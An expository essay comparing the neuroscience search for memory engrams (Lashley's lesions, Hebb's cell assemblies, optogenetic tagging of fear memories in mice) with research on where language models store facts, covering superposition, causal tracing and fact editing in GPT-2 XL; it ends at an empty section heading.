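# Are Facts in Neural Networks Localized Engrams or Distributed Traces?

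## Memory traces in brains and facts in language models

An engram is the lasting physical change in a brain that stores a particular memory. Neuroscientists have disagreed for about a century over where in the brain engrams are found. On the localized view, a memory is stored in particular cells, and finding those cells would make it possible to erase or activate the memory. On the distributed view, a memory is stored as small changes across many cells, each of which also helps store other memories, so no small group of cells holds it.

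The same disagreement has arisen over large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. A trained model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", and something in the weights must account for that. Researchers can inspect every weight and record every intermediate value, which nobody can do with a brain, but they still disagree about whether such a fact occupies a small part of the model. The dispute matters for unlearning, which means removing certain knowledge from a trained model. If knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous were stored in a few weights, deleting those weights would remove it. But if it consists of small adjustments to weights that also store ordinary biology, a deletion will probably miss some of it or damage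 the model's knowledge of biology.

### From Semon to Hebb

The German zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" in 1904. As *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) summarizes his theory, an experience excites a set of cells and leaves a persistent chemical or physical change in them, which lies dormant until part of the original situation recurs and revives it. Semon called this revival, the act of remembering, "ecphory". He declined to guess at the molecular mechanism because he thought that doing so was "a hopeless undertaking" in the science of his day. Later writers kept the word "engram" but dropped most of his theory, as *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* recounts. Semon's definition does not specify how many cells an engram occupies or how far apart they are.

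The American psychologist Karl Lashley cut rats' brains to test the theory that a habit is a fixed path of nerve cells from the sense organs to the muscles. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, compared this arrangement to a telephone system, in which only certain wires can connect two instruments. If the theory were right, a cut in the right place should abolish the habit. Eichenbaum (2016), in *Still searching for the engram*, describes experiments that contradicted this prediction. After Lashley removed a strip of cortex between the visual and frontal areas of rats, they learned a visual discrimination as fast as intact animals. He also made knife cuts between many pairs of cortical areas, but none affected how the rats learned or remembered a maze. One rat with cuts along the whole length of both hemispheres was the most capable animal he had studied.

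Removing larger amounts of cortex did impair the rats. How much a rat forgot depended on how much cortex it had lost and, "within wide limits", not on where the damage was. Lashley drew two principles from this. Equipotentiality is the capacity of any intact part of an area to take over the function of a missing part. Mass action is the rule that performance falls in proportion to the amount of tissue lost. In "In Search of the Engram", a 1950 paper summing up 33 years of such work, Lashley wrote that he sometimes felt "the necessary conclusion is that learning just is not possible".

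Lashley's evidence supported a weaker claim than the one he became known for. He noted in 1930 that the cells for a habit might be "widely and uniformly scattered", or there might be no specialized cells at all. Removing a block of tissue cannot distinguish between the two. Rats can also solve a maze by sight, smell, touch or the feel of their own movements, so an animal deprived of one kind of information could use another. Josselyn and Tonegawa suggest this as one reason why Lashley found no critical spot. Eichenbaum adds that Lashley confined his lesions to the cortex, while later work found essential sites for several kinds of memory below it. Even within the cortex, Lashley and Wiley reported in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* that some functions depend on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way, while others decline gradually with the size of the injury. *Fifty years since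 Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) states his 1950 conclusion more narrowly than the popular version does, as a claim that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex.

Lashley's student Donald Hebb (1949) proposed something in between. His learning rule, which *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* quotes in full, is that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it more effective at doing so. Cells that are active together during an experience therefore become a connected group, called a cell assembly, and activity can circulate within the group after the stimulus has gone. An assembly has definite members, as an engram in particular cells would, but they may lie far apart, and one cell may belong to several assemblies. Exciting part of an assembly can activate all of it, and destroying part weakens the memory without abolishing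 it. A scientist who removed a modest piece of an assembly and tested the animal on an easy task might therefore find nothing wrong, as Lashley often did.

### How a transformer completes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. A transformer processes the sentence about Merkel as follows.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might produce eight tokens: The, mother, tongue, of, Angela, Mer, kel, is. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. At the start, the vector encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, an early layer's contribution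 stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at a given position it computes a weight for each earlier position (and for itself), and adds in a mixture of what it finds there according to those weights. In this way the vector at "kel" can take in the fact that "Angela" and "Mer" came before it. The other part, the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. Its hidden units are what people mean by the "neurons" of a language model. If x is the vector coming in, the output of a simple MLP layer with n neurons is

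MLP(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x) vₙ

Here k₁ and v₁ are lists of weights belonging to neuron 1, and so on. The dot product k₁·x is large when x resembles k₁. The function f lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones, and f(k₁·x) is the neuron's activation. So the more closely the incoming vector x matches a neuron's k, the more of its v the neuron adds to the residual stream.

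In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that this formula describes a memory in the computer scientist's sense, a store of entries looked up by key. They found that the keys k respond to recognizable patterns in the input text and that the values v correspond to higher probabilities for certain output words. Much of the later work on locating and editing facts started from this idea. The idea does not imply that each fact has its own neuron, because the patterns are seldom unique to one fact, many neurons respond at once, and the layer's output is the sum of all their values.

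In later work, Geva and colleagues described several stages in how a model completes the Merkel sentence. Earlier MLP layers add information associated with Merkel to the residual stream at the last token of her name. The words "mother tongue" supply the relation. Attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) then carry the relevant attribute to the final position, at "is". After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing that token's vector with the vector at the final position. It then turns the scores into probabilities, and "German" gets the highest.

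The weights stay the same while the model processes a text. They correspond to Semon's dormant change, and the activations, which exist only during processing, correspond to its revival. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the two. In activation patching, for example, a researcher replaces an internal activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes. Causal tracing, the method behind the best-known claims about where facts lie in GPT models, is a version of activation patching. These experiments intervene on recall, so conclusions about storage require a further inference.

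### Three features in two dimensions

A language model has more to represent than it has neurons. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019) has 6,400 MLP neurons in each of its 48 layers, about 307,000 in all, while the English Wikipedia has millions of articles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text concerns Germany".

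For example, a layer with only two neurons can represent three features. Its activation is a pair of numbers, or a point on a plane. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 from the origin, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, the layer adds their arrows. The next layer estimates how strongly each feature is present by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow.

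| Features present | Activation of the two neurons | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer discards negative estimates, it recovers feature A perfectly when A occurs alone. When A and B occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three features occur together, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works as long as the features seldom occur together. Facts mostly meet that condition, since few sentences are about both Angela Merkel and the boiling point of ethanol.

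Suppose someone wants to remove feature B. Silencing the second neuron leaves A unchanged but turns both B and C into (−0.5, 0), so the next layer can no longer tell them apart. A more careful method could subtract from every activation the part that lies along arrow B. This eliminates B, but it also lowers the estimate for A from 1 to 0.75 when A is present alone, and lowers the estimate for C equally when C is present alone. With thousands of dimensions, the arrows can overlap far less than in this example, but there are also far more of them.

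Neither neuron in the example stands for a single feature, and real networks contain many such "polysemantic" neurons. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and concludes that the neuron is a poor unit for understanding what a network computes. Polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish superposition, however. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network may hold features in directions that do not overlap but also do not line up with its neurons. If two features lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, but an operator who knew the directions could delete either feature without affecting the other.

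This is why researchers are interested in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Ideally, each direction stands for one thing. Researchers dispute whether the model itself uses the directions they find, and random lists under suitable constraints have done about as well as learned ones on several standard benchmarks.

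### Four tests for a memory trace

Reactivation, necessity, sufficiency and specificity are four tests of whether certain units, such as cells in a mouse or neurons in a model, hold a particular memory. Biologists apply these tests to cells they marked during learning. The tests can also be expressed algebraically for a trace that consists of a change in a model's weights rather than a set of units.

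Researchers test for reactivation by checking whether the units that were active during learning are active again at recall. They rarely have a record of which parts of a language model were active when it met a fact in training, so in practice they use a weaker test, checking whether the same units respond each time the fact comes up, however the question is worded. A positive result is a good reason to study those units further, but it is only a correlation. Eichenbaum notes that cells active on both occasions might be helping to perceive the stimulus or produce the response without storing anything. Similarly, information that a researcher can extract from a model's activation may play no part in the model's answer.

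A test of necessity removes units to see whether the memory disappears. Lashley used this test, which can mislead in both directions. Removing units that store a memory may have no visible effect if there is a second copy or another way to reach the same answer. The behavior may also disappear when the removed units store nothing but are needed to express the memory, just as laryngitis can stop people from speaking without making them forget how.

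Richard Thompson's laboratory found a way around the second problem by studying a simple habit, in which an animal learns to blink at a signal that comes before an irritation of the eye. When the experimenters switched off the motor nuclei that drive the blink, the animals did not blink during training. Learned blinks appeared at once and in full form when the nuclei were working again, so the learning had happened elsewhere. The experimenters then switched off a small part of the cerebellum, the anterior interpositus nucleus and the cortex above it, during training. No learned blink appeared afterwards, and the animals had to learn from the beginning, with no savings from the earlier sessions. Eichenbaum takes these results to place the engram for this habit in that small area. Measuring savings is important here because it distinguishes a memory that never formed from one that the animal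 could not show. Relearning tests serve a similar purpose for language models by checking whether removed knowledge returns faster under further training than it would be learned from scratch.

To test sufficiency, experimenters activate the units without the usual cue and check whether this produces the memory. If it does, the units are not merely correlated with the memory. They may still hold only a small part of it, since on Hebb's account exciting a fraction of an assembly activates the rest. Artificial activation can also work through a pathway that is normally dormant. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that changing an activation along a chosen direction in a language model can alter its output in this way. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe a more demanding related test, mimicry, in which the experimenter builds the trace of an event that never happened and checks whether the animal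 acts on it. The nearest equivalent in a language model is to write a false fact into the weights.

An intervention is specific if it leaves other memories intact. For the Merkel fact, a specific deletion would preserve what the model knows about her birthplace and career, the mother tongues of other politicians, and the word "German" in general. Without a test of specificity, the other tests prove very little, because destroying an entire brain region or an entire layer passes the necessity test for every memory that depends on it. However, a specificity test covers only the memories that the experimenter thought to check, and if the units hold many features in superposition, the damage may affect memories that nobody checked. A specific effect also does not prove storage, because a unit could serve as a switch for one memory whose content lies in other units.

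### What "localized" means

Scientists have used "localized" to describe three different findings about facts in language models, and this causes much of the apparent conflict in the literature.

- Representational localization: a fact can be read from few units. The evidence is that a simple decoder with access to only those units recovers the fact on new examples. A stronger version of the claim also requires that other groups of the same size do worse, since the information may be present in many places at once.
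- Causal localization: a fact can be changed by intervening on few units. The evidence is that silencing, replacing or boosting their activations alters what the model outputs about the fact, without a general decline in performance.
- Editable localization: a fact can be rewritten by altering few weights. The evidence is that a change confined to those weights takes hold across different wordings and leaves unrelated facts as they were. To show that a region is special, one also has to try the same kind of change elsewhere, because an edit may succeed just as well in weights that had nothing to do with the original fact.

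Reactivation concerns representational localization, while necessity and sufficiency are tests of causal localization. None of the three findings guarantees either of the others. Sharma and Le compared the two kinds of localization for demographic information in a language model. They used sparse autoencoders to find where the model represented the information most strongly, then patched, boosted and removed it to find where it affected the output. The information was strongest in the early layers, but its measurable influence on the output came mostly in later ones. Intervening in the layers where the information was easiest to read would therefore have missed most of that influence.

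All three also depend on which units one counts. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and then worked out how it did so. Its method was spread across all the model's components (the input vectors, the attention, the MLP layer and the output weights). But it was compact when counted in wave frequencies, because it added angles using waves of only a few frequencies.

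Counting neurons may mislead less often than the argument from superposition suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the directions from sparse autoencoders, and that roughly a hundred neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement. But agreement applies in a large share of English sentences, and a rule used that often may well have its own neurons even if a fact about one politician does not.

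Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) took a model that had received extra training on a task and copied 0.01% of its weights into the original model, which then performed at over 95% of the level of the fully trained one. *In Search of the Engram in LLMs* calls that subset of weights an engram for the skill. The percentage is small, but in a model with a billion weights it would still be 100,000 weights. Panigrahi and colleagues found the subset by searching for one that would give this result, so their experiment shows that a small set is enough, but not how many other sets would also have worked.

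"Localized" and "distributed" are thus two ends of a scale, and the same memory can be near either end depending on the unit counted. This is also true of brains. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe the engram of a single frightening event as a complex of connected cell groups in several regions, with the hippocampus contributing the place and the amygdala the fear. Such a memory is spread across regions but may involve only a small minority of the cells in each, which is why the search for engrams revived only when biologists could mark and control individual cells.

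## Tagging and reactivating a fear memory in mice

Neurons switch on certain genes soon after they fire, and biologists use these genes to mark the cells that took part in an experience. The best known is c-fos. A gene's promoter is the stretch of DNA that controls when a cell reads the gene. Genetic engineers can join the c-fos promoter to a different gene so that recently active neurons make a protein of the experimenter's choice. *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (Liu, Ramirez et al., 2012) used this method to make the neurons that were active during a frightening event sensitive to light. When the researchers later shone light on those neurons, the mice froze in a box where they had never received a shock.

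The experiment uses contextual fear conditioning. A mouse receives foot shocks in a distinctive box, and when it is put back there, it freezes (stands motionless). Experimenters measure the memory by the percentage of time the mouse spends freezing.

### The doxycycline window

The mice carried an added gene for a protein called tTA, controlled by the c-fos promoter, so neurons made tTA when they were active. The experimenters also injected a virus into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, to deliver the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a membrane channel that makes a neuron fire when blue light strikes it. tTA switches on the channelrhodopsin gene, but the antibiotic doxycycline stops tTA from binding to the DNA. While the mice ate food containing doxycycline, tTA had no effect. Once the experimenters removed the drug, neurons that became active also made channelrhodopsin, which tagged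 them. Returning the drug ended the tagging, and the tagged cells kept their channelrhodopsin for at least five days.

Liu and colleagues chose the dentate gyrus because few of its cells respond to any one place. Earlier studies had put the share at 2–4% and found that a familiar place reactivates the same cells, while a different place activates others. The tag marked a similarly small share of cells. To check that the virus had not missed most cells, the team gave some mice a drug that causes seizures, which labeled the whole population.

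For five days before training, each mouse spent twelve minutes a day in a dim box with black walls, and the light in its brain was switched on for two three-minute periods each day. The mice hardly froze. The experimenters then took the mice off doxycycline for two days and gave them twelve shocks, each at the end of a tone, in a bright box with white walls and a grid floor. With doxycycline back in their food, the mice returned to the black box for five more days of the same sessions. They now froze about 15% of the time when the light was on, and significantly less when it was off.

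That is low compared with the roughly 60% that mice typically show in the box where they received the shocks. Liu and colleagues suspected two causes. The tag had also labeled cells that were active in the home cage during two days without doxycycline, and the light reached only one side of the brain. Correcting either problem raised the figure.

| Cells that the light could activate | Shocks in the white box | Freezing in the black box with the light on |
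|---|---|---|
| Active during two days that included training, one side of the brain | Yes | About 15% |
| The same, with the window cut to one day | Yes | About 25% |
| Active during two days that included training, both sides | Yes | About 35% |
| Active during two days that included the white box without shocks | No | No increase |
| None (a fluorescent protein in place of channelrhodopsin) | Yes | No increase |
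| Active in an open field | Yes | No significant increase |

The fluorescent-protein group shows that light in the brain does not by itself frighten a trained mouse. Mice in the no-shock group had about as many tagged cells as the main group, so exciting that many dentate cells is not enough to cause freezing either. The open-field group is the most informative because its mice had both a fear memory and a set of light-sensitive cells, but the cells had been tagged in a different place, and activating them had no significant effect. In a separate count, the overlap between cells activated in the open field and cells activated in the white box was no greater than chance would predict.

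Liu and colleagues concluded that the dentate cells represent the place, and that fear arises when the amygdala combines this representation with information about the shock. On that view, the light activated the representation of the place, which then activated the rest of the memory.

### Fear of a place where nothing happened

In the 2012 experiment, the mice had acquired their fear naturally, and the light only reactivated it. A year later, in *Creating a false memory in the hippocampus*, Ramirez used the same tools to make mice fear a place where they had never been shocked. The mice first explored one box while off doxycycline, so that the dentate cells active there were tagged. The next day, back on the drug, they were shocked in a second box while light reactivated the tagged cells. Afterwards they froze in the first box but not in a third. Mice without channelrhodopsin did not freeze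 in the first box, nor did mice shocked without the light.

This comes close to the mimicry test, but the experimenter supplied only the cue. The mouse's own learning connected the tagged cells with the shock, so the experimenter didn't need to know which physical changes make up a fear memory. By contrast, an engineer who writes a false fact into a language model's weights has to work out the change or have an algorithm compute it.

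The false memory also weakened the real one. In the second box, these mice froze less than mice that had received the same shocks without light. Similar competition occurs in ordinary conditioning. When two signals precede the same shock, each becomes less strongly associated with it than it would alone. The artificially reactivated memory of the place therefore acted much like a real cue.

The method failed in CA1, a region further along the hippocampal circuit, although light did make the tagged CA1 cells fire. About 30% of active CA1 cells overlapped between two boxes, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus, so which CA1 cells are active reveals less about where the mouse is. Ramirez suggested that CA1 relies more on the timing of activity. If so, light that fires all the tagged cells together would activate the right cells without reproducing their timing.

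Later work makes it seem less likely that the CA1 experiment failed because CA1 held no memory trace. Ramirez had used the same light settings in the dentate gyrus and CA1. Subsequent experiments have evoked freezing by stimulating tagged CA1 cells with about four light pulses a second, whereas the twenty pulses a second usually used in the dentate gyrus did not work. However, those experiments tested recall, not whether CA1 cells can serve as the cue for a new association, which the false-memory experiment required.

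Tagging more cells might not have worked better. Garner and colleagues had earlier tagged active cells across the forebrain and activated them with a drug for much longer. Their mice did not freeze in either box alone, only when the two contexts were combined. Ramirez proposed that broad, prolonged activation fuses two places into a single compound memory, while briefly activating a small group of dentate cells keeps them separate.

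### Silencing the tagged cells

Liu and colleagues noted that showing the tagged cells were sufficient to trigger recall did not show they were necessary for it. Several parts of the hippocampus probably form their own traces of the place, and CA1 receives a direct input from the cortex that bypasses the dentate gyrus. Their laboratory had also bred mice that formed and retrieved contextual fear memories without the normal dentate input to the next region, CA3.

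Denny, Kheirbek and colleagues (2014), in *Hippocampal Memory Traces Are Differentially Modulated by Experience, Time, and Adult Neurogenesis*, directly tested whether mice need the tagged cells to express a fear memory. They tagged cells in the dentate gyrus through another activity-dependent gene, Arc, and injected tamoxifen to open the tagging window and make the tag permanent. The tagged cells produced archaerhodopsin, a protein that stops a neuron from firing while light shines on it. Two weeks after training, the mice went back to the shock box for six minutes, with the light on for the first three. While the light was on, they froze less than control mice that lacked the tagging gene. After it went off, both groups froze about equally, so the silencing had blocked expression of the memory without damaging the stored memory.

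Silencing tagged cells in CA3 had a less certain effect. Freezing fell in the first minute of light, but the difference was not significant over all three minutes. A second experiment with a different silencing protein found a significant effect over the full period. In both regions, silencing cells tagged in an unrelated box left the fear memory intact, even though a similar number of cells had been tagged there.

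The findings from the mutant mice are compatible with these results if the need for dentate cells depends on how the animal learned. A mouse that never had a working path from the dentate gyrus to CA3 may store the memory by another route, while a mouse that learned with its dentate cells and suddenly loses them has no time to adjust. Silencing cells can therefore show that a particular brain was relying on them at that moment, but not that the memory could only have formed there.

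Denny and colleagues also found that only a minority of tagged cells became active again at recall. Tagged cells were active during learning, but to be engram cells they must also have been changed by it and become active again at recall. Many of the cells that experimenters activate or silence may therefore have nothing to do with the memory.

### One memory in many regions

Each of these experiments examined only the places where the experimenters had chosen to put a virus and an optical fiber. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed…*, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for the rest of the memory. They labeled active neurons in mice that had stayed in their home cages, mice that had just undergone fear conditioning, and mice that had just recalled the fear. They then made the brains transparent, imaged them whole, and used software to count the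 labeled cells in 247 regions.

The researchers ranked the regions with a new "engram index", which divides the rise in active cells from home cage to training by the difference between training and recall. A region scores high if training activates many cells and recall activates a similar number. In 117 regions, both training and recall activated significantly more cells than the home cage did. In a further experiment, recall reactivated individual cells that had been active during training more often than chance in 88 regions. The two analyses gave matching results for about 60% of the regions.

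These counts are correlational, so the team used light to activate the tagged cells in a sample of regions. This caused freezing in seven regions where nobody had demonstrated an engram for this kind of memory before, including parts of the thalamus, hypothalamus, midbrain and orbital cortex. Activating tagged cells in the primary visual cortex or the part of the touch cortex that serves the whiskers did not cause freezing, and neither did activating randomly labeled cells in the seven regions. The random labels matter most for the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region already known to drive freezing, where activating a random 20% or so of the neurons did not make the mice freeze. The memory therefore seems to depend on particular cells, even within a region that takes part.

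Roy and colleagues then activated tagged cells in several regions at once, using an engineered receptor that responds to an injected drug. Activating the cells in CA1 alone produced some freezing. Adding those in the amygdala produced more, and also adding those in part of the thalamus brought freezing to about the level of natural recall. Adding a fourth region made no further difference.

If each region held a complete copy of the memory, activating one should have been enough for full recall. The stepwise increase in freezing fits better with a memory that has parts in many regions. It does not quite establish this, because activating several regions that each send signals toward the circuits for freezing could increase freezing without adding to what the mouse recalls. Nor can we tell from the amount of freezing whether a mouse recalls the smell of the box as well as its walls. The number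 of regions that hold the memory is also uncertain, because the 117 are candidates and the experimenters intervened in only about a dozen regions.

### Cells from before, during and after the shock

Tagging with c-fos marks every neuron active over hours or days. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, used a faster method, f-FLiCRE, to find out which moments of training matter. It tags a neuron only if blue light arrives while the neuron's calcium is high, a sign that it is firing. Software tracked each mouse's posture and switched the light on and off within seconds. Depending on the group of mice, the researchers tagged CA1 cells active before the first shock, during the shocks, while the mouse froze afterwards, or while it was not freezing.

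The next day, in a neutral box, activating cells tagged during the shocks or during freezing made the mice freeze. Activating cells from the other two periods did not, though the experimenters had tagged a similar proportion of cells in each period. A second set of mice received an inhibitory protein and went back to the training box. Silencing the shock cells or the freezing cells reduced freezing, while silencing the others had no significant effect. Some of these groups were small, and the one for silencing shock cells had only four mice.

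The failure of the pre-shock cells is surprising because a mouse has to explore the box before the shock to associate the two. When Pouget and colleagues suppressed CA1 activity during this exploration, memory was worse the next day. But the cells active then do not seem to become part of the trace. The likely explanation is remapping, in which a shock causes CA1 to represent the same box with a different set of cells. The cells active when the mouse becomes afraid would then be the ones linked to the fear. This would also explain why Ramirez could build a false memory from dentate cells tagged in a harmless place, since the light made those cells fire during the shocks.

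Pouget and colleagues also recorded CA1 activity in other mice through a miniature microscope. At training, the four groups of cells were largely separate. During natural recall, however, the shock and freezing cells were no more active than the rest, and cells from all four periods reappeared about equally often. Only the freezing cells still tended to fire together. Searching for engram cells by reactivation alone would therefore have missed the distinction that stimulation and silencing revealed. Coordination among the cells seems to be what matters at recall, and counting individual active cells does not measure it.

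### An address for a pattern in the cortex

A small fraction of the cells in one region can set off recall even though the memory extends across many regions. One possible explanation is hippocampal indexing theory, which *Engram neurons* (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, 2023) reviews. In this theory, an experience activates cells across the cortex that represent its sights, sounds and other features. A set of hippocampal cells becomes active at the same time, and its connections with the cortical cells strengthen. These hippocampal cells form an index that holds something like an address for the cortical pattern and little of its content.

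During recall, a familiar smell activates part of the cortical pattern, that part activates the whole index, and the index reactivates the rest of the pattern. Shining light on tagged dentate cells activates the index directly, without the smell. Over the following weeks, repeated reactivation of the index also strengthens connections among cells in the prefrontal cortex, until recall no longer depends on the hippocampus. The remaining memory tends to preserve the gist but lose detail.

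Much of the evidence comes from manipulating cells in one brain region and observing the effects in another. Guskjolen and Cembrowski cite experiments in which silencing hippocampal engram cells kept the corresponding cortical cells from reactivating, and others in which activating dentate cells reactivated cortical cells from the original event. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) describes another experiment that fits the theory. Redondo and colleagues reactivated dentate cells from a frightening experience while the mice had a rewarding one, and the cells' association switched from fear to reward. The reverse procedure also worked. If the cells had contained the fear itself, it should have been harder to link them to reward.

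Regions other than the hippocampus can also reactivate a memory. When the hippocampus is inactive, activating tagged cells in the retrosplenial cortex can bring back both the memory and the wider cortical pattern. In the visual cortex, stimulating as few as two cells has been enough to reactivate a larger group and produce the associated behavior. These results make the index theory harder to test by stimulation, because any sufficiently connected part of one of Hebb's cell assemblies can also reactivate the whole, and no part needs to be an index. Silencing the index is a better test, because the theory predicts that the cortical pattern will then fail to return even when its own cells are healthy.

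If the theory is right, the memory's address is localized but its content is not. Destroying the address would stop the usual cues from retrieving the memory but leave the cortical pattern in place. Silent engrams raise the same possibility. We would then learn little about where the details of the event are stored by showing that hippocampal cells are necessary for recall.

### Drift, and freezing without remembering

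Some neuroscientists think the word "engram" overstates what tagging experiments have shown. Hardt and Sossin (2020), in *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, propose replacing it with more neutral terms such as "neuronal ensemble (supporting memory)". In their view, researchers have demonstrated control over behavior in these experiments, but only assume that they are controlling memory.

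One of their objections is that the cells involved in a memory change. Over 30 days, the populations of hippocampal cells involved in a spatial memory overlap by only about 15%. Dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit, last only 7 to 14 days in the hippocampus. A memory that persists while its cells and synapses change can hardly be fixed in them. Data from Denny and colleagues also suggest that the cells change. Five days after training, about 4% of the CA3 cells active in the shock box carried the tag. By 30 days the figure was 1.6%, although the drop was not statistically significant and the mice still froze strongly.

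Some of this drift is consistent with indexing theory, in which the hippocampal part of a memory becomes less important as the cortical part matures. Hardt and Sossin themselves allow that such memories may leave the hippocampus. Other evidence suggests that the original cells keep a role for longer than the overlap figures imply. In a study by Khalaf and colleagues, summarized by Colón and colleagues, old fear memories still depended on activity in the original dentate cells. Guskjolen and Cembrowski also point out that reactivation rises and falls with the strength of recall, including after forgetting and after extinction (training that teaches the animal the box is now safe). If the overlap were only a response to the same walls and smells, it should not follow the memory so closely.

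These replies show that the tagged cells matter, but not that they store the memory permanently. Most of the stimulation and silencing experiments took place within days or a couple of weeks of training, so their conclusions are best supported for that period. A language model has no equivalent of this drift after training, because its weights stay fixed until someone trains it again.

Hardt and Sossin's other main objection is that artificial freezing may not involve remembering at all, because the light may simply trigger a motor response. When a mouse explores a box, its place cells (hippocampal neurons that each fire in a certain spot) fire in sequence, whereas the light fires all the tagged cells at once. Natural recall also involves only a fraction of the tagged cells.

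Several results count against this. After the false-memory procedure, mice given a choice of two chambers avoided the one whose cells the experimenters had paired with shock, which required them to move and to tell the two places apart. Roy and colleagues found that stimulating tagged cells in CA1 or the amygdala with light produced activity across other regions that correlated with the pattern in natural recall, so the brain seems able to complete a familiar pattern from crude input.

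The best evidence comes from two controls by Pouget and colleagues. A mouse that receives a shock immediately on entering a box does not learn to fear the box. The experimenters tagged the CA1 cells that responded to such a shock, and activating them the next day caused no freezing. They also tagged cells while mice froze at an overhead threat, an instinctive response that leaves no fear of the place. Activating those cells also caused no freezing. Activating cells tagged during a shock or a bout of freezing therefore caused freezing later only if the mouse had also learned something. Behavior in mice may never settle whether the mouse then feels afraid, but the location of the stored information does not depend on the answer.

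Hardt and Sossin also object that the tag marks whole neurons, while learning may change only some of a neuron's synapses. One hippocampal neuron can take part in many memories, so silencing it affects all of them. As a control, Denny and colleagues silenced cells tagged in an unrelated place and found the fear memory intact, so the memory did not depend on just any group of cells. To learn whether silencing the fear cells also impairs other memories, they would have had to silence those cells and test whether the mice still remembered something else.

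## Tracing and editing a fact in a GPT model

A researcher can change one fact in a language model and then check thousands of others, whereas an experimenter who silences tagged cells in a mouse can test only a few of the animal's other memories. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-2 XL in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and their results made localization the standard view of how language models store facts. They measured which internal states the model relies on when it recalls a fact, then rewrote facts by changing weights in the layers they had identified. The measurements and the edits seemed to confirm each other until Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

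### Restoring one state at a time

Meng and colleagues called their measurement causal tracing. They ran the model in three different ways on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records the residual stream at every token after every layer. Each recorded vector is a hidden state.
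2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"). The model loses most of its information about what the sentence concerns, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the same noise but resets one hidden state to its value from the clean run. The later layers continue from there.

The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability of the right answer in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer shows where a single clean state restores most of the lost probability.

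Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring parts of the clean run had these average effects:

| What the researchers restored | Where | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
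| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | About 8 |

The effect at the end of the prompt was expected, since the model's answer comes from that position. The effect at the last subject token was new. Restoring one vector out of several hundred recovered almost half of the lost probability. A GPT model reads from left to right, so at the end of "Needle" it has not yet processed "is in downtown". The state at that token must therefore hold information about the Space Needle that the model can use later, rather than a reply to a question it has not yet read.

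The third row of the table suggests that this information comes mainly from MLP layers, and a further experiment supported this. The researchers restored a clean state in one layer but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in early layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Blocking attention in the same way did not produce this pattern.

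The peak at "layer 17" covers layers 13 to 22, which contain 64,000 neurons. The researchers restored the output of ten MLP layers at a time because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. The peak is also an average, and some facts differ from it. For the fact about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the product's name.

Meng and colleagues proposed from these results that middle MLP layers recall the subject's properties, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Tracing alone could not establish this because it intervenes only on recall.

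### Writing a new fact into one matrix

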